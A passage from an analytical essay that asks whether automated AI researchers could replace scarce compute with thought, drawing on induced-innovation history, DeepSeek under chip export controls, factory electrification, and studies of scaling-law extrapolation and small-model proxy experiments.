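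In most groups, patenting then peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp used later citations to measure how useful each year's patents were to later inventors, and found that usefulness mostly declined over time. Researchers had taken the better ideas first. If saving compute follows the same course, the assumption behind d = 1 fails, and a burst of compute-saving inventions could fade while chips were still scarce. The estimate depends on the citation measure, however. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce patenting in the energy-saving groups.

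Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a slower response in industries across 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, the number of green patents was 3.4% higher, and the effect grew as they allowed a longer lag. Inventors also apply for patents early to secure their claim, and Känzig and Williamson found that green patenting tended to rise before measured energy efficiency did. The one-year lag in Popp's draft is therefore the time it takes to start inventing, and the benefits arrive later.

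### Cotton during the American Civil War

Oil prices and American technology may both respond to the state of the economy, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied a shock less affected by this problem. The American Civil War cut Britain's supply of cotton from the southern states for reasons unrelated to British machinery. Spinners had to turn to Indian cotton, which was lower in quality and harder to prepare for spinning.

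Inventors responded with a burst of patents for spinning machinery, apparently designed for Indian cotton. They were improving the input that had become relatively abundant, whereas Hicks's idea implies they would have tried to stretch the supply of scarce American cotton. Acemoglu's lecture notes explain this by the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of cotton, which Hanlon's estimates put above 1, so the market-size effect dominated. The relative price of Indian cotton even recovered as the new machinery came into use, although Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. In Acemoglu's basic model, such a recovery requires an elasticity above 2. The war lasted four years, so inventors probably responded within a few years of the shock, and perhaps sooner.

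The choice between American and Indian cotton is more like the choice AI companies in China have had to make between the best chips and inferior ones than the choice between chips and researchers. It is a poor match for the latter because chips and researchers are far less alike than the two kinds of cotton.

### Compute under export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adjusted by using chips the rules allowed, building models that needed less compute and optimising their software better. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the first rules. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*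 (2025), DeepSeek reported in December 2024, 26 months after the first rules, that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million.

According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given piece of text. It was also an early large model to do much of its training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Because H800s exchange data more slowly than the unrestricted version, DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote low-level software to keep the chips calculating while data was in transit. That work replaced compute with engineers' time, and it closely resembles the development of machinery for Indian cotton. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, at an assumed rental price, and leaves out all the earlier experiments, so it gives little indication of how much compute DeepSeek saved in research.

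Whether scarcity caused the savings is disputed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* calls efficient training methods in China a "direct result" of the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes a similar view, citing a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study covered chip companies, not AI developers, and higher spending shows only that they did more research. Induced innovation is a claim about the direction of research, so testing it would require evidence that the extra work went into saving whatever the controls had made scarce.

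DeepSeek may also have been less short of chips than the scarcity explanation implies. RAND notes that the first export controls let through chips that matched the performance of American ones, and that slow updates gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise attributes part of DeepSeek's success to failures in how the United States implemented earlier controls. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy analyst, told Congress that DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading firm, and that such firms routinely make their own data centres faster. On this account, DeepSeek's engineers would have optimised hard even without the controls.

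Companies with far more chips made similar savings. According to an article in The Wire China, leading American companies constantly improve what they get from a fixed compute budget, with small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku as examples. Epoch AI likewise found rapid progress in AI software while experiment compute was growing quickly. This weakens the case that export controls were necessary for DeepSeek's savings. It is less damaging to induced innovation in general, because compute is the largest research expense even for companies that have a lot of it, so they too have reason to economise. A better test would compare how fast Chinese and American companies cut their compute needs before and after October 2022, allowing for the techniques each side copied from the other.

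Scarce compute may also slow the search for ways to save it, since testing new methods takes compute. Acemoglu's basic model leaves this out because its inventors pay for research out of general output. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress for this reason, and The Wire China makes the same objection to the idea that the controls backfired. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain more from each compute-saving idea but have fewer chances to test one.

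Invention has not ended Chinese developers' shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* predicted that even after R1 had lowered training costs, the compute needed to run models would limit how widely Chinese companies could offer them abroad. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because in Acemoglu's model the scarce input then stays more expensive relative to the abundant one than it was before, even after inventors have fully responded. The export controls also changed the ratio of researchers to chips far less than automated research would, so DeepSeek's savings are evidence about the first and probably easiest steps of a much longer adjustment.

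## What the electrification of factories shows about reorganisation

A better technique can take decades to come into wide use, and the best-known example is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and productivity surged only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that he offered it as an analogy for computers, which had spread widely without raising measured productivity much.

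### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the change from the accounts of engineers who lived through it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned "line shafts" that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

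The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The mill could now draw its power from a distant river, but the work inside went on as before. A laboratory that gave its researchers' current tasks to AI systems and changed nothing else would be at a similar stage.

In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own short shaft and motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Workers could switch off a group they did not need, and a factory typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

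With "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. This often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group rarely reached their heaviest loads at the same time. But managers could now place machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and repair one machine while the rest kept going. F. B. Crocker, a professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, concluded that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the estimates of early enthusiasts, but even a fraction of that gain would far exceed the saving on fuel.

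### The surge of the 1920s

The figures below come from Devine, who took the productivity indexes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

One measure of the pace is the adjustment half-life, the time it takes to close half the gap between the techniques in use and those suited to current inputs. If the end point was a fully electric industry, the half-life was about 15 years at the pace of 1909–19 and about nine years at the pace of the 1920s. Reorganisation lagged behind the rise in the motors' share, because that share includes group drive, and unit drive probably became the most common form only after the First World War.

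Growth in total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined, rose even more sharply. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that in American manufacturing it went from 0.2% a year in 1909–19 to 5.3% a year in 1919–29. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

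Changes in the labour market may also have contributed to the productivity surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and inflation-adjusted industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and these labour-market changes together. Growth-accounting studies cited by Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electricity.

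Damron also tested this explanation on individual factories, using state records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills with electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9% relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of these gains, so the most likely source was better arrangement of the machines.

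Mills that only partly electrified are more informative about reorganisation. All-electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This compares different mills, not the same mills before and after electrification, and the records do not include how mills arranged their machines. In the worked example based on Jones's formula, a half-finished redesign brought most of the gain, and the mill results are a reason not to assume that this will happen in practice. If the parts of a new technique are worth little without each other, a laboratory midway through its redesign would get much less of the gain than in that example.

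### Why it took forty years

David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. New factories did not have this problem. The cotton mills that opened in North Carolina after 1915 were overwhelmingly electric, and by 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in the state's cotton mills, compared with 41% in the older industry of Massachusetts. A shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. Putty-clay models describe this kind of delay. A shortage of money made the delay worse, since factories with more capital were more likely to electrify.

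The power grid was also unfinished. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities. Over that decade, steam turbines and long-distance transmission made central power stations cheaper, and utilities merged into regional networks. Until transmission lines reached a factory, it had to build its own power plant or do without electricity. Damron found that factories within 30 km of a hydropower plant were more likely to use electricity, while those 30 to 70 km away were no more likely to use it than those farther away.

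Factories also lacked suitable machines. Toolmakers had always built for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. An engineer complained that year that nothing would really change until toolmakers designed the tool and the motor for each other. A 1928 textbook still described designing them together as only a trend, although engineers had been arguing about unit drive at their meetings since 1895.

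Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, separated the wait for power from the other delays. They compared industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification with industries that had used little, both in counties near early hydropower plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 km of a plant, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 the productivity gap between industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of energy use had widened by about 10% more near hydropower than elsewhere. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries also used more capital, employed relatively fewer craftsmen and had a wider variety of occupations.

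When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the long lag reappeared. Much of the national delay therefore seems to have come from waiting for affordable power, and manufacturers with affordable power reorganised faster than the traditional account implies. It is hard to tell how much faster from a census taken every ten years. Some of the early gain may also have come from cheaper energy. The fullest kind of reorganisation, which depended on unit drive, cannot explain the early gain because unit drive was still rare in 1900.

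### Learning to run a new kind of factory

Even with buildings, power and machines in place, somebody has to work out how to use them. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies this problem in French cotton spinning, where new machines moved the work from people's homes into mills. No one yet knew how best to lay out a mill, carry power through it or pay the workers. Output per worker in the already mechanised mills rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840.

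Most of that growth came from unproductive mills disappearing. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, and by 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Only 5% of these mills survived the period, compared with 12% of paper mills and 38% of metalworks. Those two industries also adopted new machinery, but they had worked in plants for centuries, and their productivity rose across the whole range. The contrast suggests that reorganisation, more than mechanisation, caused so many mills to be unproductive and fail.

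Floor plans survive for 59 of the spinning mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and varied widely in proportion, which suggests that their owners did not yet know which layout worked best. Later mills converged on about three storeys and a more oblong shape. In 1806 the newer half of the mills, most of them no more than three years old, were 58% more productive than the older half, and differences in machinery did not explain the gap. Learning to operate the machines was probably not the main difficulty, since the older mills had had more time to do it. By 1840 newer mills no longer had a productivity advantage.

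Knowledge of how to run a mill spread slowly. In 1806, mills near a highly productive one were much more productive, a pattern that had nearly vanished by 1840. Britain, which had more experience, banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and its manufacturers began to write manuals only in the 1830s. Learning to manage workers took even longer, and Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that cotton spinners needed two generations to develop efficient methods.

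American factories had a similar problem. Devine notes that the gains from unit drive were not automatic, and that in 1905 Detroit's electricity company was lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them for free. Countries that could copy a finished system moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan, which relied entirely on borrowed technology, had electrified its factories further than the United States by 1930.

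### Which delays automated researchers could shorten

Automated researchers would have the clearest advantage in design. A French mill owner tested a layout by building it, and a bad one could ruin him. Automated researchers could draft many ways of organising research at once, rewrite the software each one needs, and drop the failures without losing much. They would still have to try the promising ones on real experiments, which take as long as the training runs involved.

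Training time should shrink even more. Each spinner had to get used to factory hours, whereas a company that has taught one AI system a new method can give the same instructions, or the same trained model, to every copy. The people still in charge could become the bottleneck if they insist on approving each change.

Imitation would be almost immediate inside a company but slower between companies, which have the same reasons for secrecy as Britain's cotton industry. The first laboratory to automate would also have nobody to copy. Britain and Japan electrified quickly because others had already made the mistakes, so their speed is a poor guide to a pioneer's.

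Faster thinking speeds up construction much less. A company still has to wait for new chips, data centres and power lines, and old equipment stays in use until it pays to replace it. How much this delays AI research depends on whether the new techniques need new hardware. If researchers can run them on existing clusters, laboratories will face no close equivalent of the old plants and missing power lines that held up electrification. This is the best reason to expect laboratories to reorganise faster than factories did, and it does not require AI systems to be especially clever. If the techniques do need new hardware, even a small amount of building could take up most of the time. Suppose a reorganisation takes ten years, nine spent on design and training and one on construction. Thinking 30 times faster would cut the total to 1.3 years, of which construction would take one year.

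The economic problem is also different. Factories were adopting a newly abundant power source, and since energy was a tiny part of their costs, an owner could put off the change for years without much harm. Laboratories would be economising on a scarce and costly input, so they would have more reason to hurry. But they would also need a kind of technique that electrification did not require. David and Wright found that the industries with the fastest growth in output per worker in the 1920s also tended to have the fastest growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had merely been substituting between labour and capital, the two measures should have moved in opposite directions. In Jones's terms, electrification looks more like a rise in A\*, the general productivity of techniques, than a move along the envelope. It is therefore much better evidence about how long reorganisation takes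 than about how far researchers can replace chips.

The closest thing to such a replacement is unit drive, under which manufacturers installed several times the motor capacity they strictly needed so that they could get more out of their machines and floor space. A laboratory might similarly devote an enormous amount of thought to each experiment. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64% with only 8% more capital and 5% less labour. Electrification caused only part of this large gain, which is still far short of the 10- to 30-fold speed-up that Forethought's preferred values imply.

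## Smaller experiments and extrapolation from scaling laws

A 10- to 30-fold speed-up on a fixed stock of chips would require techniques that get far more progress out of each unit of compute. The most direct technique is to test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones, which AI companies already do routinely. How much automated researchers could add depends on how much experiment compute still goes into large runs and how far researchers can shrink those runs before the results no longer extrapolate reliably.

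### How developers divide their compute

Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a small part of R&D compute spending. Their figure for OpenAI is rough because Epoch AI had to assume how many years the company's reported research costs covered. It also had to estimate the cost of the final runs from outside evidence, including satellite images of the data centre where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5.

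*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports direct measurements for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The project used 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Development, which covers trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings, took 82.2% of that total, up from about 50% for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to extra stages of training, each of which needs its own experiments.

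| Stage of training | Share of compute spent on development | Development hours per hour of final run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a large body of text | 68.5% | 2 |
| Further training on selected data | 97.5% | 39 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 97.1% | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% | 10–13 |

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports an even smaller share for Moshi, a speech model. Final training used under 4% of the project's compute, and failed experiments used 10%. The paper notes that speech researchers have little of the accumulated knowledge that lets language researchers experiment on small models. This may partly explain why the share for final training was so low, though one project isn't enough evidence to establish that.

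None of these figures shows how large the experiments were. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that outsiders do not know the composition of experiment compute, and that AI companies could publish it. Shrinking experiments could save a lot of compute if a few large test runs for the final training run use most of it, but little if most of it already goes into tiny runs.

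### Fitting a scaling law

Extrapolation works because a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a power law in compute over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used similar fits to argue that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and trained the model Chinchilla on that basis. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute.

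To make such a prediction, researchers train a "ladder" of models, each larger than the last. They hold the recipe constant, which means the same data, the same design and the same amount of text per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so that only scale changes. They record the loss at the end of each run and fit the curve

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, a is the size of the reducible part when C = 1, and b is the rate at which that part shrinks. Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −b, which researchers can extend to the size they care about. To compare two methods, they build a ladder for each and see which line is lower at the target.

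Suppose a laboratory plans a training run of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure compute, and wants to know whether a new method, B, would beat its current method, A. It trains four models with each method, using between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP for each model. With C in units of 10^21 FLOP, the fits give E = 1.70 for both methods, a = 0.600 and b = 0.150 for A, and a = 0.606 and b = 0.160 for B. These numbers are invented but close to those for real language models.

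| Training compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.391 | 3.530 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.897 | 2.966 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.548 | 2.576 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.300 | 2.306 |
| 10^24 FLOP (extrapolated) | 1.913 | 1.901 |

B is worse at all four sizes the laboratory has tried, but it improves faster with scale. The curves cross just beyond the largest of these sizes, at about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. At the target scale, B is ahead by 0.012, and A would need 48% more compute to match it. The eight small runs use 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total. Training both methods at full size would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 900 times as much.

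This saving comes with greater sensitivity to errors in b. If noise led the laboratory to estimate B's exponent as 0.150 instead of 0.160, it would overestimate B's reducible loss by 2.3% at one order of magnitude beyond the ladder and by 7% at three. This is equivalent to underestimating B's compute advantage by a factor of 1.15 at one order of magnitude, 1.33 at two and 1.54 at three. The last factor is larger than B's real advantage, so the laboratory would predict a loss of 1.915 for B and wrongly keep A.

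An error in E is harder to notice. A curve with E fixed at 1.75 matches all four of A's small-scale losses to within 0.006, but it predicts a loss of 1.935 at the target, which is too high by almost twice the gap between the methods. If the laboratory makes the same mistake for both methods, however, most of the error cancels, and B's predicted loss is still lower by 0.011. Choosing between two methods can therefore be easier than predicting the loss of either.

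### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

A ladder is informative only if each model on it is reasonably well trained. The most troublesome setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In ordinary networks, the best learning rate falls as layers get wider, because each step changes all of a layer's weights at once, and those changes add up to a larger effect in a wider layer.

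In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published a method called maximal update parametrisation, or µP. It adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate to the layer's width, so that a training step has about the same effect at every width. Researchers can then find the best learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Yang's team transferred settings from a model of 40 million parameters to one of 6.7 billion, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

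The best learning rate also depends on the data, which µP does not address. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on a well-known collection of web text and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original collection gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher rate. Most laboratories test datasets at a single setting, so their choice between these two would have depended largely on which learning rate they happened to use.

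Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. When steps are very small, the outcome depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles the test data. Larger steps add effects that depend on the size of the model and the exact setting. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the results of small models and those of carefully tuned larger ones was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. Establishing this took over 20,000 training runs, but other laboratories can adopt the rule without repeating them. The largest models tested had only a billion parameters, so Wang and colleagues have not shown that the rule holds at the sizes companies train.

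### How often small runs identify the better option

A direct test of whether small experiments predict results at larger scale requires training the large models too, including the ones a company would have rejected. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 collections of training text. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated the runs with different random starting points. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better results at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

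Ranking the collections using models with 150 million parameters, which takes roughly 2% of the compute, was correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave more correct decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size. This is surprising given the worked example, where ranking at one size fails and fitting succeeds. Ranking must fail whenever two curves cross between the small size and the target, and the curves in *DataDecide* appeared to cross often, though noise makes true crossings hard to identify. Presumably, errors in the estimated exponents caused as many wrong decisions as allowing for crossings prevented.

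How researchers score the small models matters at least as much as how they extrapolate. A tiny model gets hard questions wrong whatever its training data, so its test scores are less informative than the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Using scores based on this probability, Magnusson and colleagues could predict over 80% of comparisons on five well-known tests, two of them in programming, from runs with 0.01% of the target model's compute. Results on two mathematics tests remained almost unpredictable.

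*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) develops this approach for reasoning and aims to predict the results of models with up to 32 billion parameters from models with 1 billion. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave small models a worked solution and measured how closely the models' predictions followed it, word by word. On the *DataDecide* collections, their best measure was right for over 85% of pairs with about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ordinary test scores needed around 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

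This is a clear case of thought replacing compute, since somebody has to write the worked solutions. Patel and colleagues had other AI models write them, and automated researchers could produce them in any quantity. But the result probably somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures after seeing the results. They also found that no single measure works best in every setting, and a laboratory facing a new decision would have to choose its measure in advance.

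The same paper shows that scores are much harder to predict than rankings. It cites Lourie and colleagues, who found that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably. When Patel and colleagues used the early part of one model's training to predict its scores after 18 times as much training, their method was off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 for the usual methods.

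All these tests of ranking agreement used models trained with far less compute than frontier models. The largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, or 14,000 to 70,000 times as much. Nobody has published a comparable test at that size, because it would mean paying to train dozens of frontier models and discarding most of them. *DataDecide* and the work that followed it compare datasets. Results for new training algorithms and model designs may carry over to larger scales less well, particularly if some of their effects are absent at small scale.

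### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers now rely on it for reasoning and for work that takes many steps. It is also harder to study cheaply. Test scores have a maximum, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

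R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R_0 is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s the steepness of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the results closely followed the prediction when they extended the run to 100,000. A larger model's results also closely followed the prediction between 16,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours.

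Their comparisons of training methods show that short runs can mislead, because early scores depend on how quickly a model improves as well as how well it can eventually perform. Some methods that led at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind later. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Other choices, such as how to average the results of different attempts, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

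Estimating the ceiling, R_max, takes long runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the curve flattens only very late, so a fit to early data cannot determine R_max reliably. The paper instead fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which describes the early part of the curve but has no ceiling. It also finds that a model's loss before reinforcement learning predicts its performance afterwards, so laboratories could compare pretraining methods without running reinforcement learning for each one.

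Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained models for 200 steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone kept improving along the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. Before the extension the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, so the laboratory could not have known which would predict better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

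In these studies of language models, researchers extrapolated over a factor of two or three in compute, whereas predictions of GPT-4's loss extrapolated over a factor of thousands. Longer extrapolation may be possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a factor of up to 100, but in two video-game environments. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that results from small language models can be used to predict how efficiently larger ones learn mathematics, and that the efficiency gains from increasing model size gradually shrink.

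If reinforcement-learning experiments stay large, they limit how much compute a laboratory can save by shrinking its other experiments. Reinforcement-learning experiments took up roughly a fifth of Olmo 3's development compute. If researchers could halve the size of these experiments and make all the others 100 times smaller, the same programme would need about a tenth of the original compute, and over 90% of that would go to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had instead made up half of development compute, the programme would still need about a quarter of the original compute.

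### More runs or larger ones

Forethought considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter, meaning those that are a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the size of the largest training runs at the time. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of these. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions. It adds that over the past ten years the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not need a constant number of near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about progress with fixed compute, because the number of experiments researchers could run at any given absolute size kept growing throughout that decade.

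A fixed budget allows 100 times as many runs if each is one hundredth of the size. Whether the smaller runs are better depends on how well small-scale results predict large-scale ones, and a simple model gives a rough threshold. Suppose a laboratory can do ten full-size test runs and the quality of its ideas follows a normal distribution. The best of ten ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. With the smaller runs, the laboratory can test 1,000 ideas, and the best of those will on average be 3.24 standard deviations better. But the laboratory has to choose by the small-scale results, so its expected gain is 3.24 × r, where r is the correlation between results at the two sizes. In this model, the smaller runs are better if r is above about 0.48 (1.54/3.24).

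Small runs are better if r is above 0.47, which in this model means they rank about 66% of pairs correctly. At the 80% found in *DataDecide*, r would be about 0.81 and the expected gain 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 from full-size runs. The threshold rises with the budget, because each additional idea adds less to the expected gain. For a laboratory choosing between 100 full-size runs and 10,000 small ones, the small runs would be better only if r were at least 0.65, or about 73% of pairs ranked correctly.

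Testing 1,000 ideas also means thinking of them, writing the code and interpreting the results. A team of human researchers might manage only a few dozen in the same time, and would sensibly spend its compute on larger runs. Automated researchers would make it practical to test all 1,000 in small runs. Small runs are therefore a technique in Jones's sense, suited to a higher ratio of cognitive labour to compute than laboratories have now. The model overstates their benefit in one respect, since it assumes that the last 990 ideas are as good on average as the first ten. Researchers who can already tell which ideas are promising would test those first and gain less from testing the rest.

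## Effects that appear only in the largest training runs

Small runs are a good guide to large ones only when small and large models respond to a change in similar ways. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites his remark as evidence for a compute bottleneck. Several problems could explain what he described. The benefit of an improvement may change as models grow, or small models may lack an ability that large ones have. Some faults arise only in large runs, and some training methods work only on a model that is already capable. Some of these problems require more large experiments than others, and so limit automated researchers much more.

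### Improvements that depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated, from over 200 evaluations of language models built between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cited this estimate as a total gain of 22,000-fold and tried to trace it to particular inventions. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one.

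Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. An LSTM, the design that the Transformer displaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a small model with all the improvements they tested, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 21.7 times. A laboratory that tests a thousand ideas one by one should therefore expect the successful ones to achieve less together than their individual results suggest. The researchers then added published estimates for inventions they had not tested, namely better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This raised the total gain to about 76 times, still far short of 22,000.

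They then trained LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with older components, each at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both kinds of Transformer, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so the newer components helped about equally at every size. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply that this ratio more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

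When the results are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, though it made little difference at the sizes Kaplan had tested. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

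Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives 2.1 times at the frontier, and its 76-fold gain for small models is equivalent to 1.5 times a year. Over 11 years, the difference between 1.5 and 2.1 compounds to a factor of about 40.

The frontier figure is fragile because it relies on extrapolating over more than four orders of magnitude, and the final experiments took only three days on eight chips. If the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. Gundlach and colleagues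 also warn that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as Transformers.

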